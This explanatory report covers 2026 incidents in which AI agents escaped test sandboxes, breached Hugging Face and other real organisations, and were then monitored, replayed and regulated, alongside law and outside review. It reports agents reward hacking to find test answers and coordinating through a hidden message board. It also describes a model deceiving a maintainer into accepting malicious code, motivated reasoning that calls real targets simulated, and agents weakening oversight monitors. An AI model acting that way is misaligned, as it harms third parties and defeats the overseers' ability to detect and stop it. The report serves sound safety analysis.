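In 2026, agents repeatedly got past the limits that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had set for them. The five main cases below all happened during training, testing or internal use, and in most of them the agents had fewer safeguards than the versions customers use.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI built this model to work alone for very long periods, and it had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In the case described earlier, where it publicly posted a result meant only for colleagues, it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox.

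OpenAI's tests had not predicted this behaviour, and then the sandbox failed too. The harm was small but permanent. OpenAI says six successive record-setting entries in a public contest credited the method, including one from an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

OpenAI paused internal use, then restored limited access with the new safeguards described earlier. One action those safeguards missed in OpenAI's replays was an attempt to stop every program the model was allowed to stop on a machine. The attempt failed only by luck, because the command timed out. OpenAI rated it low-severity, which may be fair, since losing one machine's work is minor.

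### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model could hack. The company had turned off some safeguards so that the models wouldn't refuse to hack during the test. The agents escaped their isolated environment, shared discoveries with one another and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account and an application that belonged to customers of two other companies. The breach did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

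Containment failed first, but OpenAI also had several chances to stop the agents:

| Date | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board | The leaders who later handled the response didn't know how significant the messages were |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
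| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | Asked Hugging Face the next day whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the tests, and found the link to Hugging Face a day later |

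The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) rightly emphasizes incident response, because the June alert came two weeks before the breach.

The test itself was part of the cause. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

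OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but many kept attacking Hugging Face because they thought the grading program would check how they had found those answers. It did not, so the attack did not raise their scores.

Some agents found the others' messages and refused to join in, but refusing protects people only if nearly every agent does it. If each of 100 agents independently has a 95% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refuse is about 0.6%.

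OpenAI responded by isolating the research model's weights and strengthening its sandboxes. It also required monitoring of tests and training in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It set clearer rules for who can stop a run and began training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

### The August pause

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, once it met new safety and security requirements.

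OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also concluded that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities, so the pause doesn't show what OpenAI would have done after the breach alone.

Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This argument is weak when applied to testing, because Anthropic had disclosed about three weeks earlier that its models had attacked real organisations during tests it ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public products.

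### How Claude reached three outside organisations

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations while trying to complete a hacking exercise.

The exercises ran on systems belonging to Irregular, a testing contractor. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other and left the connection open. Neither company checked the connection properly or watched the runs as they happened.

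In the most serious incident, Claude got into a database and could read several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. The earliest incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July hadn't noticed either.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began the review, and notified the organisations four days later. It promised wider monitoring of test runs and stricter checks on contractors.

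One contractor's mistake can affect several developers. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that Irregular had made the same error with some of OpenAI's models. Meta also disclosed that a model had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured its internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office.

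Anthropic describes its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. The open connection does explain how Claude got onto the internet, but it doesn't fully explain why Claude carried on:

- Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and never stopped for that reason.
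- Mythos 5 recognised that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks said 2026.
- An internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real.

Only one of the six runs ended because the model recognised a real target. The other five suggest a problem with the models' judgement as well as with the set-up.

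### The UK institute's test of Mythos 5

Shivam reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times on seven models between 25 and 28 July. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could find their own tools, and it turned off safeguards against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

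In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to deceive the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI (2026) found no real-world harm.

Live oversight was the part of the plan that failed. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour, but the tests had begun three days earlier. Obsolete credits AISI with a thorough report, but asks why AISI was running internet-connected hacking tests without better live monitoring four days after OpenAI's disclosure. The question is fair because AISI's job is to understand these risks.

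AISI has since searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour and is adding live monitoring and finer network controls, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that AISI will also run future tests without internet access.

AISI then recreated the situation to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. When they changed the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the attack rate did not fall.

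*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated, which AISI calls motivated reasoning. A model that was merely confused would probably make mistakes in both directions, but Mythos 5 never used bad reasoning to conclude that a target was real.

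The targets in the replays really were simulated, so Mythos 5's conclusion was correct there, even if its reasons were bad. The original attack is stronger evidence because its target was real. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend treating this behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They also warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, since a monitor that reads the model's reasoning might accept them.

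In the institute's later test of Astra, explicitly ruling out the internet nearly eliminated attacks on outside targets. A clear prohibition may therefore work better than telling a model who could get hurt, although the models and tests differed.

In Anthropic's own replays from one point in the original run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed they were being tested. If they noticed, much of the improvement might disappear in real use.

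### The September containment failure

OpenAI's next failure came after it had tightened its sandboxes and expanded its monitoring. On 20 September, an agent in training was supposed to answer questions using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The known harm was negligible.

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the two assumptions in OpenAI's safety case, that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The model did reach the internet, and the monitor caught it quickly, as assumed. But the safety case also needed to show that staff would stop the run promptly, and they took about two and a half hours.

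Training had not prevented the behaviour either, though OpenAI says the reward signal correctly penalised it. The company abandoned training of that model.

OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune, and training resumed on 1 October without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents now practise in an "offline world" of stored web pages. This limits what they can practise, but OpenAI says training and most tests don't need the live internet.

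OpenAI also used agents to attack its own training systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said on 23 October that they had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. It is good that testers found these first, but the number of weaknesses suggests that OpenAI had been too confident that its systems were isolated.

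### Would the new monitoring have stopped the July breach?

OpenAI's best-known evidence of improvement is a replay of the Hugging Face incident with its current monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. Even if staff had been as slow as they were in September, they would have responded more than a day before the breach.

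The replay is limited evidence, mainly because OpenAI already knew what had happened and, during its investigation, used that knowledge to make its monitor better at detecting the kinds of behaviour involved. A good result on the same incident therefore doesn't establish that the monitor would catch a new one. OpenAI also ran the replay itself, and Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) notes that nobody has published an independent validation.

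A single incident is also weak evidence of how often the monitor works. Even if OpenAI had picked the incident at random, one success in one attempt would show with 95% confidence only that the monitor catches at least 5% of such incidents. OpenAI would need about 59 successes in a row to show a catch rate of at least 95%, by the same calculation as for test runs without a failure.

An alert also helps only if staff act on it. OpenAI received one on 27 June and let the test continue. The published result doesn't include the number of false alarms staff would have faced in the same hours, which would affect how quickly they reached the real alert.

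The September incident is better evidence that the monitoring works, because the monitor caught something new while it was happening. But it was only one incident, and OpenAI can't count the ones its monitors miss. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of its internal monitoring during coding work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

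### Did the methods work or fail?

One reading of these cases is that the methods worked. The organisations found the problems, stopped the tests and published what had gone wrong, and Anthropic found its own incidents because OpenAI had disclosed the first. The time it took to notice and stop a problem also fell:

| Case | Time until somebody recognised the problem and stopped the tests |
|---|---|
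| Claude and the three organisations | About three months from the earliest incidents |
| Hugging Face | Nearly eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access, with a short break in July |
| AISI's test | Up to three days |
| OpenAI in September | Under three hours |

This is real progress, although the cases differ and everyone was watching more closely after July.

The earlier cases give little support to the optimistic reading. Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI knew who was responsible, and a software maintainer stopped Mythos 5's malicious code before AISI's staff did. The five cases are also only some of the known problems. According to UA.News, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

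The other explanation, that the agents had become too capable for their containment, fits only some of the failures. The Hugging Face breach supports it, since the agents found previously unknown flaws in the sandbox's software, and so does OpenAI's later red-teaming. But it doesn't explain Anthropic's incidents or AISI's, where the agents didn't need to break out because they already had internet access. Anthropic's models also used only basic hacking techniques.

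A better explanation for much of the harm is that developers had useful safeguards but didn't apply them to their own tests. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the standing instructions and surrounding software from its products, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in preliminary experiments. Developers have to turn off some safeguards to measure hacking ability, but a monitor that only watches doesn't change the score, so the measurement didn't require running the July tests without one.

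These cases strengthen the argument for strict safeguards before launch, and show that it applies to tests as well as internal use. Hacking tests can be riskier than ordinary use because the agent has fewer restrictions, more time to think and instructions to break into something. The newsletter attacksurfaceai, which links OpenAI's first two cases, calls for much more attention to how companies govern models they use internally. Similarly, if the online shop's engineers turn off approvals for a trial because it is "only a test", they need to check first that the agent can't reach the real customer database.

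On balance, the failures are stronger evidence that developers used their methods poorly before July than that the methods are flawed. The evidence since then supports monitoring more than containment. OpenAI detected the September escape quickly, but the agent got out even though OpenAI had already strengthened its sandboxes once.

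## Who outside the company checks, and what does the law require?

Most of what the public knows about the failures of 2026 comes from the organisations responsible for them. Outside assessors can check these accounts, though they usually see only what a developer agrees to show them. Regulators can demand more, but lawyers disagree about whether the EU's rules cover testing and internal use, where the main failures happened.

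### How deep can an outsider look?

| Form of check | What the outsider sees | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a finished model | The model, sometimes with fewer safeguards | What happened during training and internal use |
| Reviewing a risk report | The developer's argument and some of its evidence | Evidence the developer left out |
| Working inside the company | Code, records and staff, within an agreed scope | Anything outside that scope |

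Testing a finished model requires the least access. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI under a voluntary agreement to test ChatGPT Agent. CAISI found two new security weaknesses, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Such tests can catch faults the developer missed, but they come too late to prevent harm during training.

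A reviewer can find a weak argument in a risk report without running any tests. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions METR's review of an early Anthropic report on sabotage risk and describes a plan to assess whole companies instead of single models. Assessing whole companies makes sense for agents used internally, because a company may run several unreleased models under the same monitoring.

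METR tried this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a problem. As part of the work, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways a misbehaving model could escape notice, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

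### The summer pilot at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms:

- Access: the researchers could use internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff.
- Security: they had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.
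- Reporting: OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary.
- Redaction: OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

The researchers found several weaknesses, including some that could have let agents avoid monitoring or security limits. OpenAI says it has fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

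This was a good result for about six weeks of one person's work. It is less useful as public evidence, because readers of the summary can't judge how serious the weaknesses were. METR and Redwood said they expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

Outside assessors who need a company's permission to come back have a reason to be tactful. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, another outside report on OpenAI's agents, argued that such work should not be called independent if OpenAI can redact it and cut off later access. That goes too far, since METR and Redwood did publish unwelcome findings.

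### What the November agreements cover

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations it calls embedded assessors. The main terms, as quoted by thezvi, are:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Length and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
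| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models that only staff use |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

If Apollo's six people work full time, they will spend about 17 times as much time at OpenAI as the two researchers in the summer pilot did. Two further assessments may follow. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a broader test of monitoring, and Transluce hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 to look at how test results influence release decisions.

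Apollo's publication terms are the most detailed. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, which is a clear improvement on the summer pilot.

The rule for interviews is stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo can publish this if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits the conclusions. The public would then know that some information was missing, but not that a monitor had been off.

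Apollo may also be unable to find the evidence on its own. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, which can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

Goodfire's work looks more like technical help than an outside check, and thezvi compares it to contract work for OpenAI. The work could still make the models safer.

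### Is this the access OpenAI promised?

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Critics say the November agreements fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

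Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety employees. According to thezvi, the stated reason involved how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration, and the firings could make other employees more cautious about talking to assessors.

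OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

The critics are right about the gap, since none of the four agreements includes a check on whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The Hugging Face breach shows why this matters. OpenAI's staff misjudged early warnings, and an assessor would find such failures more easily in messages and interviews than in a model's training data. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents like the breach, but its agreement doesn't include them.

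Companies have a legitimate reason to set limits on outside evaluators. Reuters reports in The Straits Times that they worry evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, and METR does work with several competing developers. Company devices and escorts reduce the risk that files leave the building, but evaluators will still remember what they read. Confidentiality rules can protect what they remember without stopping them from asking an unapproved colleague what went wrong.

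### How Anthropic's policy provides for outside review

Since version 3.2 of its policy, in April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of a Risk Report. The Trust can also approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic chooses. Somebody other than management can therefore start a review, although Anthropic set up the Trust and still proposes the reviewers.

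METR's review of the August Risk Report questioned Anthropic's judgement on its AI research threshold, and is the best evidence that outside reviews can be critical of the developer. But because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of the company's.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares developers without needing inside access. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June. Seven experts then graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators such as tests for dangerous abilities, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

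| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The lowest grades were for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling much more powerful AI. No company got better than D+. The panel also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause. It recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before staff use a model widely. The panel published this advice in July, the month of the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI has since introduced a review before wide internal use.

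The grades are more useful for comparing how open and well organised companies are than for choosing a safe agent. The experts used their own judgment to weight the indicators, and a company that publishes little gets a low grade even if it does more in private. Companies score better on one indicator for answering the institute's own survey, and on another for endorsing a statement on superintelligence. The evidence also predates the summer's incidents, so the grades don't reflect how OpenAI and Anthropic handled them.

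### What the law requires before and after launch

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) lists model tests, adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity among these duties. The Act's Code of Practice explains in more detail how to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code and Meta did not.

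California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to the largest developers of frontier models. They mainly require each developer to publish how it manages catastrophic risk and then follow what it published.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Duties since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
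| Before launch | Assess and reduce systemic risks, test the model and report to the EU's AI Office | Publish a safety framework and a report on the new model | Publish a safety framework |
| After launch | Keep monitoring, and update the risk assessment | Follow the framework and review it every year | Follow the framework |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
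| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be €600 million, which makes the American fines look trivial.

The reporting deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, which means they help only if the developer's monitoring works. Anthropic didn't notice its earliest break-ins for about three months, so even a 24-hour deadline wouldn't have produced an earlier report.

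These laws also do little about ordinary accidents. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. If the online shop's agent leaks customers' addresses, data-protection law will matter much more to the shop than these laws will.

### What powers does the European Commission have?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Under its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can demand source code, weights and access equal to or greater than that of the developer's own employees. It can also require the developer to switch off logs that would reveal what its inspectors looked at. In urgent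 cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

On paper, this is much stronger than anything OpenAI has given its assessors. The Commission can also appoint outside experts, but it must consider any contract they have had with an AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. That protects their independence, but it could make it harder to appoint organisations such as METR and Apollo, which have some of the most relevant experience.

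The Commission may struggle to use these powers often. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that only 40 people at the AI Office worked on AI safety. The office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers to help it find problems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

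### How OpenAI turns legal duties into procedure

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it complies with California's law and the EU Code. For an agent, the procedure in the OpenAI framework works roughly like this:

1. Place the model in a risk tier. There are three tiers for each of three areas: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, and loss of control. The framework also covers harmful manipulation but has no tiers for it yet.
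2. Test it before release. Staff compare the results with scores chosen beforehand and consider other evidence, such as expert red-teaming.
3. Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI writes down why, and what could make that reasoning stop being true.
4. Record the assessment in a model report.
5. Reassess after launch. Further training, a riskier integration or a serious incident can require a new assessment. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether the report needs an update.
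6. Report incidents. Staff check each incident against the relevant laws and send the authorities the required information within the deadline.
7. Review the whole framework at least once a year, and publish material changes within 30 days.

If OpenAI connects an agent already on sale to a payment service, the agent can now spend money even though the model hasn't changed. OpenAI has to reassess the model and update its report if this materially increases a systemic risk. Many new tools won't meet that condition, because errors such as a wrongly placed order aren't catastrophic.

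The framework covers more than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in some respects. It defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, while the Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework also has tiers for loss of control, whereas the Preparedness Framework leaves long-range autonomy to research. A model at the middle tier does long tasks about as well as an expert and can reliably evade many kinds of detection. Most of these tiers are still exploratory, so it isn't clear how firmly OpenAI would apply them.

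OpenAI's framework also has some gaps. OpenAI "may" consult outside experts, but the framework doesn't generally require it. OpenAI can skip a six-monthly update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The framework covers internal use only when a model might get around oversight.

### Which American commitments are voluntary?

No general US law requires developers to give the government access to a model before release. An executive order from June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 within days of its launch, according to the Future of Life Institute. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues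 that this amounts to a licensing system in practice. That description is reasonable, since a developer that refuses voluntary access may fear a ban.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September, is also voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors a month before there is a common standard to apply. According to ITPro, OpenAI says its November agreements support the commitment to independent assessments it made under the Accord.

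### Do the EU rules cover tests and internal use?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, argues that this exemption clearly covers the summer's incidents. In Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaping agent has gone into service.

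An unnamed Commission official gives the opposite view there, saying that the Commission won't police tests themselves but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The analogy reveals a weakness in its position, because laboratory safety rules apply before anything escapes. Under the Commission's reading, if two developers ran equally careless tests and only one developer's model escaped and affected the EU market, only that developer would have broken the law.

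Another argument for applying the Act is that its Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks from developing a model as well as from selling it, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* notes. A developer could therefore breach that duty by testing a model carelessly, at least if the model is already on the market. It is less clear whether the Act covers unreleased models. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may, and points out that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach. The Commission could therefore reach different conclusions about two models involved in the same incident.

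SB 53 is clearer about internal use. It requires large developers to include risks from internal use in their frameworks and to send California regular summaries of their assessments of those risks.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission used its first requests to leading developers to ask, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission also wants to know how many incidents there were and whether they affected European companies.

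The Commission received the answers on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is studying the replies, and it has not found that either company broke the law.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. Using these laws avoids the EU's question about when a model enters the market. Bonta argues that OpenAI endangered the public by testing dangerous models without enough safeguards and misled people about its safety.

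OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a company spokesperson says the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and points to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. No court has ruled on the claims.

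California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two OpenAI defendants would owe $400,000 in total, which is negligible for them. The state is also asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An order to change how it tests agents would probably affect OpenAI much more than the fine.
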